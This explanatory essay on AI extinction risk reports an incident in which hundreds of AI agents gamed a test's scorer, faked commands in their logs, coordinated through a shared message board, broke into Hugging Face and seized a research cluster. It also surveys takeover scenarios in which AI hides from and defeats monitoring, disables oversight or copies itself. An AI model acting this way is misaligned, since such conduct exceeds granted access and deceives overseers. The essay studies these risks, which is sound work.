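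On 8 July an agent that was stuck on one of these found a place where it could leave notes for other agents, and asked for help. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke in using previously unknown security flaws and login details they had found online. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by themselves.

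Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the test's hidden codes without doing the exercises. They could have got full marks by submitting the codes, but they had read the published paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI had never set up that check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the check worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test, as early reports had said.

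METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most agents had more than one.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
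| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. The model that made them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### What the agents wanted

The incident strongly supports the weak form of instrumental convergence. Nobody had asked the agents to gather access to other people's computers, but two thirds of the agents in the table had an interest in doing so. OpenAI found that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gathering access, information and login details that might be useful to the group. After losing access to Hugging Face on 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's systems, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster.

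It is also relevant to Thorstad's bank. The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours quickly joined in. One decided that it should not harm a real company's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

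The agents did have some scruples. Some left, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". Another agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access, but checked with the group first in case this counted as manipulation. A second agent told it not to send the email. These agents were willing to break into a company's servers but hesitated to email a stranger, so their values had generalised oddly from what they learned in training.

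Neither investigation found a lasting aim to rule or any wish to control people. Nearly all the motives traced back to a test score. One agent organised hundreds of others and hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. When its helpers found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its record ends soon afterwards. This is what one would expect if it wanted access only as a means to a better score.

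The agents were also surprisingly willing to die, if that word applies. Several ran experiments that could crash their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. One accepted "permadeath", as it was called on the message board, as a condition of a test. Many of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the hidden code, so survival was no longer much use to them. This is evidence against an inbuilt urge to survive, but it fits Omohundro's reasoning, in which survival matters only because it serves a goal. And when a model runs as thousands of copies with similar goals, losing one copy does little to hinder those goals.

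### Two readings of the incident

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion, speaking only for herself. Six months earlier, the known cheating involved single agents editing tests or looking up answers. Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. She imagined a group of agents keeping a hidden presence inside an AI company and interfering with the systems meant to detect it. The group could recruit newer and more capable models as the company built them. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gradually gain control of the company, and later of the governments and armed forces that depended on its models. Cotra thought agents would probably be able to establish such a presence within about six months.

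Cotra was also worried by how the agents treated their records. About 7% of the records the investigators read contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The agents were practising ways to fool the automatic scorer, and the fakes METR found were small and obvious. But the same methods could have misled a person reading the records, and she thought the agents could easily have tried harder to do that if they had needed to fool people.

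Some sceptics were more suspicious of OpenAI's motives than of the agents'. The cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, for its article *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the company's July disclosure was "very obviously a PR announcement first". He may be right, but METR itself read about 1,300 of the agents' records, without payment, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI invented the behaviour.

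A stronger sceptical reading is that this was reward hacking on a huge scale, produced by an unusual set-up. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. During a training run that contributed to that model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and training rewarded them for it. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents on some tasks, which it believes led to the secret messaging. It then gave the agents exercises they couldn't solve, huge budgets and no good way to give up. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the tendency to break into other systems fell more than 100-fold.

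The sceptical reading better describes these agents' goals. It is much less reassuring about what more capable agents might do, because the third premise requires only that systems seek power as a means to another goal, and here a test score was enough to make hundreds of agents attack a company. Thorstad's strongest claim remains unproven, since no agent had to weigh its score against anything like the fate of humanity, and breaking into servers is far less serious.

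Cotra's path to takeover also requires a group of agents to keep a common aim for months, whereas these agents' aims came from tasks that ended within days. The message board is some evidence that this obstacle is smaller than it looks. After about ten hours, the agent that started the board was running out of budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same exercise, which continued and expanded the research. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the methods that earlier agents had left there.

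## Could they overpower humanity and kill everyone?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July broke into one company's servers and took over one research cluster. Overpowering humanity would be far harder, and killing everyone would be a further step that a system in control might have no reason to take. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step needs its own evidence. Even an unprecedented disaster would leave people scattered across the world in very different circumstances, and some might adapt.

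### What AI systems would have in their favour

AI systems would have some advantages that no human conspirators have ever had, including speed. *AI 2027* assumes that its most advanced AI thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so it could do a century's worth of planning in six months. This would help enormously with hacking or research, but much less with work limited by slow physical processes, such as construction.

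AI systems are also easy to copy. Raising and training a new engineer takes about twenty years, but a new copy of a model starts with all the original's abilities. Copies may also find it easier to trust each other. People planning a coup risk betrayal each time they recruit somebody, but copies of one model have the same training and can often predict what the others will do. They don't always agree, though, and some of the agents in July refused to join the attack.

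People may add to these advantages by relying on AI. If hospitals, banks and electricity grids all ran on the same few models, switching those models off could kill people. Sienicki and Sienicki give this dependence as one reason an off switch might not be enough. They also point out that a system may run in many places at once, and that people may not realise in time that they need to stop it.

### What they would need

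*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that countries' power will come to depend on how capable their AI systems are and how many chips they have to run them on. A rogue AI system would also be limited by the number of chips it could use. If it had stolen a thousandth of the world's AI chips, it would be greatly outnumbered by the systems running on the rest, provided those stayed on the side of humans.

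The chips also depend on people. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, one of them a vice president at Google, list what machines would have to take over before they could manage alone: mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres, internet cables and the supply chains that connect them. They thought a superintelligence would protect people because it would recognise that it depends on them, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. They also expected each big step towards full automation to give people a chance to intervene.

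Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, objects that intelligence is different from power. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, he considers a superintelligence that tries to turn the planet into paperclip factories. He says it would need planning permission, campaigners would take it to court, and activists would block the bulldozers.

Walsh is right that the world is full of obstacles, but they mainly stop those who act openly and against other people's wishes. The agents in July acted without asking Hugging Face for permission. Companies are already trying to automate as much work as they can because it is profitable, so a chance to intervene protects people only if they are willing to give up the profit.

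An AI's dependence on people protects much better against extinction than against takeover. An AI that controlled a government could make people run the power stations, just as dictators rely on others to grow their food. But if it killed those people before machines could replace them, it would soon lose its electricity. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning on both sides, records a similar argument from one optimist, who thinks superintelligence will probably arrive before AI can maintain itself, so if it caused civilisation to collapse, the AI would stop running while some humans survived.

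AI's dependence on human workers is a good reason to doubt that it could kill everyone in the next few years, but the argument has two weaknesses. First, a system might not care about its own survival, as some of the agents in July didn't, although it would then have to kill everyone before the power failed. Second, that dependence would last only until robots could do the work. Richards and colleagues expected robotics to keep lagging behind software, because software is much quicker to copy and improve, but AI that was very good at engineering could narrow that gap.

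### What current systems can and cannot do

Governments set up the *International AI Safety Report* after a 2023 summit in Britain to review the evidence. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) examined loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It mostly left out the gradual loss of influence that could come from relying on AI too much. Experts disagreed widely about the danger. Some thought human extinction was plausible, while others expected that AI would never become capable enough or that monitoring would catch the problem.

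Humans would lose control of AI systems only if the systems had the ability to undermine that control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so where people deployed them. A customer-service chatbot, for example, has little opportunity to copy itself, but a system with access to a cloud provider's computers has much more.

Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the abilities AI would need to overpower humanity. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. In another laboratory test, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up the model) to a new server. Models were also getting better at recognising when they were being tested.

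But the models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. They failed at long tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. When they did misbehave, they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. A takeover would require them to combine many abilities over a long period in the real world, and Bengio and colleagues judged that the models couldn't do this.

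Parts of that assessment went out of date within months. In February, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November, METR was reporting that agents could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, though at a 50% success rate. Outside the laboratory, the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept getting past obstacles for days.

People still cite the February report's conclusion that current abilities were insufficient for a loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated it in August, citing that report, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* also relied on the report in September, so neither is a new assessment. The conclusion is probably still correct, because controlling a research cluster is very far from controlling the world's armies and power stations. But the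 claim that agents can't keep going or cope with obstacles now gives it much less support.

### The comparison with species that people wiped out

People who expect a takeover often compare it to what humans have done to other animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but they survive only where people leave them enough forest. They argue that if AI became as superior to humans as humans are to chimpanzees, people would be just as much at its mercy.

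Richards and colleagues reply that intelligence doesn't decide which species die out. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, plants spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped to cause a mass extinction that killed off three quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. One species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its climate or habitat, and in their view AI does none of these on its own.

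The Devonian example shows that a species can cause extinctions without being intelligent, but intelligence can still help. People can hunt or farm almost anywhere because they were intelligent enough to invent tools and cooperate in large groups. The example is also not very comforting, because the plants did the damage by growing, without any hostility, and people who fear an indifferent superintelligence expect something very similar.

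The comparison with animals has other weaknesses. Many of the species that people exterminated, such as the dodo, lived on a single island. Rats live almost everywhere, and people, though far more intelligent, haven't got rid of them despite centuries of trying. Humans are at least as widespread as rats and much better at planning. People also decide how to train AI, whereas dodos had no influence over how sailors behaved. The comparison is good evidence that a more capable species can destroy another without meaning to, but it is little evidence of how likely AI is to do that to humans.

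### Why an AI in control might kill people, or spare them

Soares gives the basic case in *But why would the AI kill us?* An AI that was completely indifferent to people would still want energy. It could get some from living things and far more from the sun, but if it surrounded the sun with machines to collect that energy, the Earth would freeze. It would also have reason to see people as a threat, because they might build another superintelligence to compete with it.

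Being useful to AI would protect people only for a while. The number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented, and Soares thinks most remaining horses are kept because some people like them. An AI that liked having humans around would spare them too, but he thinks making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares had ignored how much an AI would lose by sparing people. Keeping the Earth habitable would probably delay its expansion into space by about a month, which is one twelve-billionth of a billion-year plan. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting animals and places they will never see. Even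 very slight concern for people could therefore be enough for an AI to spare them, though very slight dislike could also be enough for it to kill them.

Christiano thought conflict was a more likely cause of death. If several AI systems were at war, a few days' delay could decide which one won, so none could risk slowing down to spare humans. Having many rival AI systems might make a takeover less likely, but it could also make one deadlier. A weak system might also kill large numbers of people because it couldn't defeat them any other way. This is somewhat reassuring, since the systems with the most reason to kill would be the least able to reach everyone. A system strong enough to find every human would face little threat from them and could guard them with little effort.

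In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated how likely these possibilities are. He assumed that misaligned AI systems had already seized practically all power, and he defined extinction as every human dying as a result within 300 years.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% |
| The takeover itself, or efforts to hold on to power | 5% |
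| AI systems actively want people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% |
| **All causes** | **about 25%** |

Greenblatt also guessed that about 35% of people would die if humanity survived. Together with the 25% chance of extinction, this means about half of all people would die on average. He called these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

The figure for industrial growth depends mostly on whether AI systems would care about people at all. Greenblatt gave an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because training left them with one or because someone else, perhaps even an alien civilisation, might reward them for it. He gave an 80% chance that such a motive would be enough to save people. Multiplying the two gives 68%, which he adjusted slightly for stronger motives and for systems that don't want to grow quickly. A reader of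 the Redwood Research post accepted the reasoning but couldn't put the chance of any concern for people above 10–15%. Using that range instead of 85% lowers the 68% to 8–12%.

Another reader, commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, doubted that an AI that cared slightly about people would act on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. An AI might likewise mildly prefer that people survived but always find something better to do with the resources. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of concern, the kind that makes someone accept a small loss. He thought that even people who care mostly about the total amount of good in the universe wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

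Some agents in July still had scruples after training that rewarded cheating, which is weak evidence for Greenblatt's view. But most agents overrode those scruples, so it is hard to predict which would remain in a much more capable system.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examines whether an AI could cause human extinction. It does not consider whether an AI would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The scientist, engineer and mathematician on the team were all sceptical. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

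They looked at three routes:

- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.
- **Engineered pandemics** were a plausible threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach them in some other way.
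- **Climate change** of the ordinary kind would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could in principle leave none, but an AI would have to organise their production on an industrial scale without international monitors stopping it.

The last survivors would be the hardest to kill, because they would be the people in the most remote places or the best shelters. According to Vermeer, a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. To leave only 4,000, it would have to spare just one person in two million.

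RAND concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. It would have to aim for extinction, and control the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough. Finally, it would have to keep operating without people, because killing the remaining survivors would take further action after society had collapsed.

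Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. His team found two routes to extinction that it couldn't rule out, which counts against the sceptical hypothesis. But each route would be immensely difficult, and neither could happen by accident. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits.

RAND's analysis is most convincing for an AI that attacks while people still run the world, and less so for one that has completely taken over. An AI that controlled the world's land and energy could make the planet uninhabitable just by building on it, even if it weren't aiming at extinction. It could also take its time. Isolated communities might survive a sudden attack, but it is hard to see how they would stay hidden for a century from machines that controlled everything else.

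### The AI 2027 story

*AI 2027* has two endings, and in one of them everybody dies. It is useful because it describes each step in enough detail to show what has to be true for the story to work. (The AI Futures Project has since revised the dates.)

| Year | What happens | What the story assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Agent-5, an AI built by the fictional company OpenBrain, becomes the US government's most trusted adviser. It could attempt a coup but waits, because people might still pull the plug | It has hidden long-term aims and has defeated the systems that monitor it |
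| 2028 | Agent-5 warns the US military about new Chinese weapons, and China's AI gives Beijing the same kind of warning. Both countries put AI in charge of more weapons | Fear of the rival outweighs fear of the AI |
| 2028 | Special economic zones, free of most regulation, are making a million robots a month by December | AI can solve the remaining problems in robotics and build factories very quickly |
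| 2029 | The two AI systems negotiate a peace treaty under which a new joint AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. It secretly serves their aims | AI systems with different aims can make secret deals and keep them, and inspectors can't tell |
| 2030 | Consensus-1 runs out of space, kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors | It cares too little about people to leave them any room |

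The story addresses several of the objections above. The AI doesn't kill the people it depends on until robots can replace them. People have plenty of chances to intervene, but every step looks profitable or necessary for defence, and they trust the AI more with each week that passes without a betrayal. By 2030, Consensus-1 has everything on RAND's list.

The number of robots is one of the scenario's weaker points. If production started at a million a month and doubled every year, factories would make about 30 million robots in the eighteen months before the attack. If it doubled every six months, they would make about 60 million. A robot that never rests works about four times as many hours as a person, so 60 million could replace about 240 million of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. That might be enough, because an economy with no people to feed would need far fewer workers. But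 Consensus-1 is supposed to be unusually cautious, and attacking with so few robots would be a considerable risk.

The story also depends on copies of the AI coordinating without anyone noticing. In the other ending, humanity survives because OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down and the company takes a fairly ordinary precaution, cutting the private link between copies of an earlier system, Agent-4. Researchers then question isolated copies about their past work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they tell contradictory lies, and OpenBrain shuts the system down.

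The killing is harder to explain than the takeover. Agent-5 is willing to wait because delaying space colonisation by a few years would reduce what it could eventually reach by only a tiny fraction. By the same reasoning, Consensus-1 would give up almost nothing by leaving people a small part of the Earth. According to a note in the scenario, an AI that wanted to preserve the Earth could get its materials from Mercury and the asteroids instead. So the massacre makes sense only if Consensus-1 has practically no concern for living people. It does keep scans of their brains, and it breeds humanlike creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything it does. Soares argued similarly in his reply to Christiano that an AI might well care a little about something like humans, and replace the real ones with a version it preferred.

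## How extinction could come without a hostile AI

In the *AI 2027* story, an AI system with its own aims kills people to take their space. AI could also lead to disaster while doing roughly what its owners asked. Governments and companies might stop needing most people and then stop listening to them. Somebody might use AI to commit mass murder, or one country might attack another because it fears the other's AI. All of these could be catastrophic, but it is much harder to see how any would kill everyone.

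### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), a position paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, is the best-known account of a slow loss of human influence. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because they need people. A government that ruins its citizens collects less tax, has trouble finding soldiers and risks strikes or revolt. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and policed the streets, a government could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself.

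People could hand control to AI without anyone planning it, because those who refused would fall behind their competitors. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One lets AI make every decision and grows by 15% a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 10%. After 20 years, the company run by people has 29% of their combined size, and after 50 years it has about 10%. Countries face similar pressure. A leader who gave up growth or military strength to keep people in charge might lose power to a rival who didn't.

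The losses would also reinforce each other. Whoever controls the economy can influence laws and culture, and laws and attitudes friendlier to AI would let it take over more of the economy. The process would be gradual only compared with a sudden takeover. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says it might take just a few years, and calls it the "Phase 2" problem because humanity would face it even after solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse.

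Kulveit and colleagues' point about culture comes closest to explaining how people might die out. In the past, a society whose beliefs stopped its members from working or having children lost out to its neighbours, which limited the spread of such beliefs. A society whose machines did the work and the fighting could prosper even if its members believed that humans should disappear.

Some countries already have governments that don't depend much on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, compares future governments funded by AI to states that live on oil revenue. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the last two. Saudi Arabia spends a lot of its oil money on jobs and subsidies for its citizens but gives them little say in how it is governed, so the comparison is better evidence for disempowerment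 than for mass death. Norway also grew rich on oil but remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions can survive if they are strong before the money arrives. This fits the paper's advice to pass the tax early, while governments still have a reason to care what their citizens want.

The economic part of the argument also depends on how much work AI takes over. In the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), workers' share of income falls during automation, then recovers to between about 40% and 67%, depending on how many new tasks appear for people to do. This is reassuring if AI can do only some jobs, but a superintelligence could do the new tasks too. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as programming. The paper predicts that if AI did transform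 the economy and governments didn't redistribute the gains, a small group, such as the owners of AI companies and data centres, would probably capture them.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everybody would.

| | Why people might lose influence | Why they might keep it |
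|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI does the work, so wages disappear | People still own the companies and receive the profits, and governments can tax anything AI systems earn |
| Culture | AI produces most of what people read and watch | People choose what to pay for, and tend to copy those who are doing well |
| State | Governments no longer need citizens' labour | Voters and officials keep their legal powers, and AI advisers can warn them |

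A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If they had solved alignment, they could ask a truthful superintelligence whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to make a deal. The notes include a guess that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

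Rule by a few dozen people wouldn't count as the disempowerment of humanity, but the difference might not matter much to the other eight billion.

The notes also include an attempt at the best case for the opposite view. In this scenario, about twenty companies compete to sell AI, and most customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. Customers who insist on the truth start fewer companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Aligned AI can defend people's interests only if people choose to use it that way and then listen to it.

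*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new legal form for AI agents, argues that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a good reason to expect voters to defend themselves in the early stages, but a weaker one later, because a vote matters only if whoever controls the police and the army respects the result.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that in scenarios like this one people drift towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Their feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas in history people notice what is happening to them, organise and push back. The anger at data centres in 2026 supports this, because it came long before AI had taken most people's jobs. But Jedlička doesn't expect resistance to make the transition peaceful. Fear of advanced AI might itself cause major social conflict before the technology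 arrives.

Even if humanity lost all its influence, it would go extinct only if something else happened, such as an AI-run economy turning farmland over to other uses or polluting the planet until people couldn't live on it. People would have years to see this coming, and anyone who still had money or power would have strong reasons to stop it. Disempowerment is therefore much more plausible than extinction, at least in the first few decades. The long run is less reassuring. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND study, points out that an AI with permanent control would not need to act quickly. People with no influence would also be unable to correct the later mistakes of an indifferent economy.

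### Deliberate misuse

An aligned system could still help a murderer unless its developers trained it to refuse. The main worry is biological weapons.

The risk depends heavily on how many people have the skill to kill everyone. Suppose a thousand people in the world would do it if they could, and one person in a million has the skill. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.001, so there is probably nobody. If AI gave the skill to one person in a thousand, the expected number would be one.

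*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites a recent warning from an international group of experts that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. In 2025 several large developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons, which is weaker than finding that they would. Making a weapon also requires materials and physical work, and researchers find it hard to measure how much a model helps.

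In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that in British government tests, models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish.

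Developers can't simply remove dangerous biological knowledge from AI models. A Google DeepMind researcher said that information AI uses to make a vaccine could also help to create a weapon (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a model often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one because it doesn't know what the user will do with the answer. They would rather focus on later stages of an attack, for example by screening purchases of biological materials. Screening would also stop attackers who didn't use AI, but it protects people only if suppliers everywhere do it.

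Misuse could plausibly kill a very large number of people. Extinction is much less likely, partly because hardly anyone wants it. Governments and most terrorist groups want something for themselves or their followers, which they can't enjoy if everyone is dead. RAND found that somebody would have to go after the last survivors, which would be even harder for human attackers than for an AI, because attackers who lived long enough to do it would be survivors themselves. They would have to hand the job to machines that could carry on without them, or design an attack that needed no follow-up. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of the possible causes, concludes that human extinction may seem unlikely but can't be ruled out, which is also a fair description of extinction through misuse.

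### War between states that fear losing a race

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would bring three dangers. Either country could lose, the race could start a war, and whoever was ahead could lose control of the AI. These dangers are linked because fear of losing gives both sides a reason to automate their weapons and spend less time on safety.

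An AI arms race could make nuclear war more likely. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, which tempts them to let AI decide when to launch. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in charge of that decision, but the Soviet Union built a system called "dead hand" that partly automated retaliation, and a weaker country might want something similar. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each overestimate their own strength and go to war expecting to win.

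The most direct cause would be a preventive attack, in which a country strikes before its rival becomes too strong. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that China could have reason to attack without being certain that American AI would threaten its survival. Suppose its leaders thought there was a 50% chance that AI could give a country overwhelming power, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then destroy the Chinese state. The combined chance of destruction would be 10%. If the leaders considered that outcome as bad as nuclear war, a strike certain to stop the American programme would benefit them only if its chance of starting a nuclear war was below 10%.

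A strike on a nuclear power's data centres would probably carry a higher risk than that, and might not work. Rendall and colleagues add that most politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to go to war over it. That could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war. Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is.

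American promises could lower the 40% in this example and make an attack less tempting. Patell and Guest see two difficulties. A promise made now has to hold when breaking it would bring far more power than any country has ever had, and the leaders who made it may no longer be in office. But promises could help without removing all doubt. If they halved the 40%, an attack would make sense only if its risk of nuclear war was below 5%.

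A nuclear war could kill billions, but it would probably leave survivors. Extinction is more likely to come from weaker precautions during a race to build AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on AI with general human-level abilities. If ten teams each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their mistakes were unrelated, there would be a 65% chance that at least one team made that mistake. But such a mistake leads to extinction only if the system then overpowers humanity, so this risk depends on the rogue-AI argument. Someone who rejects that argument can still accept the danger of war.

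It is also unclear whether both countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues find little sign in China's public behaviour that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they think American companies and officials have done most to spread the idea of a race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd for a country in a race. But China could start racing if it came to believe American claims that a race is under way. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share what they learn about alignment even with their rivals, as the United States did when it shared with the Soviet Union technology that prevented the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

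### Are these ordinary political problems?

Many objections to the rogue-AI argument don't apply to these routes. Thorstad doubts that AI systems would want to disempower people, but a terrorist could use an obedient AI, and a government could start a war over an AI that nobody has built yet. Kapoor and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because more research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no research could show that its risk is zero.

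Kapoor and Narayanan also take inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power very seriously, but they think these are unlikely to be existential. They think such harms come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, as factory owners used machines during the Industrial Revolution. Societies already have ways to deal with this, including taxes, competition law and elections. They want to keep power from concentrating, which often means making AI more widely available. They admit that this conflicts with containing a superintelligence. It could also give more people access to dangerous tools.

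A political problem can still be a serious one, as the threat of nuclear war shows. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution also leaves out one reason conditions improved. Factories couldn't run without workers, so workers could strike, and governments needed soldiers and taxpayers, so they had to give people something in return. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove this leverage. If they are right, ordinary politics could still solve the problem, but people would have to act while employers and governments still needed their work.

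## What the probability estimates mean

An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down next year by counting how many similar houses burned down last year. Nobody can do that for human extinction, which has never happened. When someone puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10%, the number is a degree of belief, meaning how confident that person is that it will happen.

A probability estimate for extinction expresses a degree of belief, but it is still a definite claim. Someone who says 10% is about as confident of extinction as of drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Degrees of belief also have to be consistent with each other. Nobody can consistently give extinction a 10% chance and existential catastrophe a 5% chance, because every extinction is an existential catastrophe. If a person gives a 10% chance to each of a large number of unrelated events, about a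 tenth of them should happen. Researchers can use this to check people's forecasts of elections, but not their forecasts of extinction.

A probability estimate doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Two people may both say 10%, one after years of study and the other because it seems about right for something unlikely but worrying. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Most other people hear it the way they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

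### How the event, time span and condition change the number

People could report any of the claims in this table as "10%". The right-hand column converts each one into a chance of human extinction within ten years. The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year up to 2100, that there is a 50% chance somebody builds superintelligence in the period, and that AI causes no catastrophe unless somebody does. It also assumes that a quarter of existential catastrophes kill everyone, which was Greenblatt's guess about takeovers.

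| What has a 10% chance | Chance of extinction within ten years |
|---|---|
| Extinction within ten years | 10% |
| Extinction within ten years, if somebody builds superintelligence in that time | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe within ten years | 2.5% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 1.4% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, if somebody builds superintelligence by then | 0.17% |

The top and bottom figures differ by a factor of about sixty.

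A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year. If the annual risk stayed at that level, the total by 2100 would be 54%, but few people expect it to stay constant. Someone who thinks superintelligence will arrive within ten years, and that humanity will be fairly safe if it survives the arrival, could give 10% for the decade and 11% for the century.

Even careful writers confuse human extinction with existential catastrophe, which also includes futures where billions of people are alive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports Toby Ord's estimate of one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but Ord was estimating the chance of any existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

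"Catastrophe" can also mean something far smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. The experts gave 18 of these risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual.

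### What the surveys found

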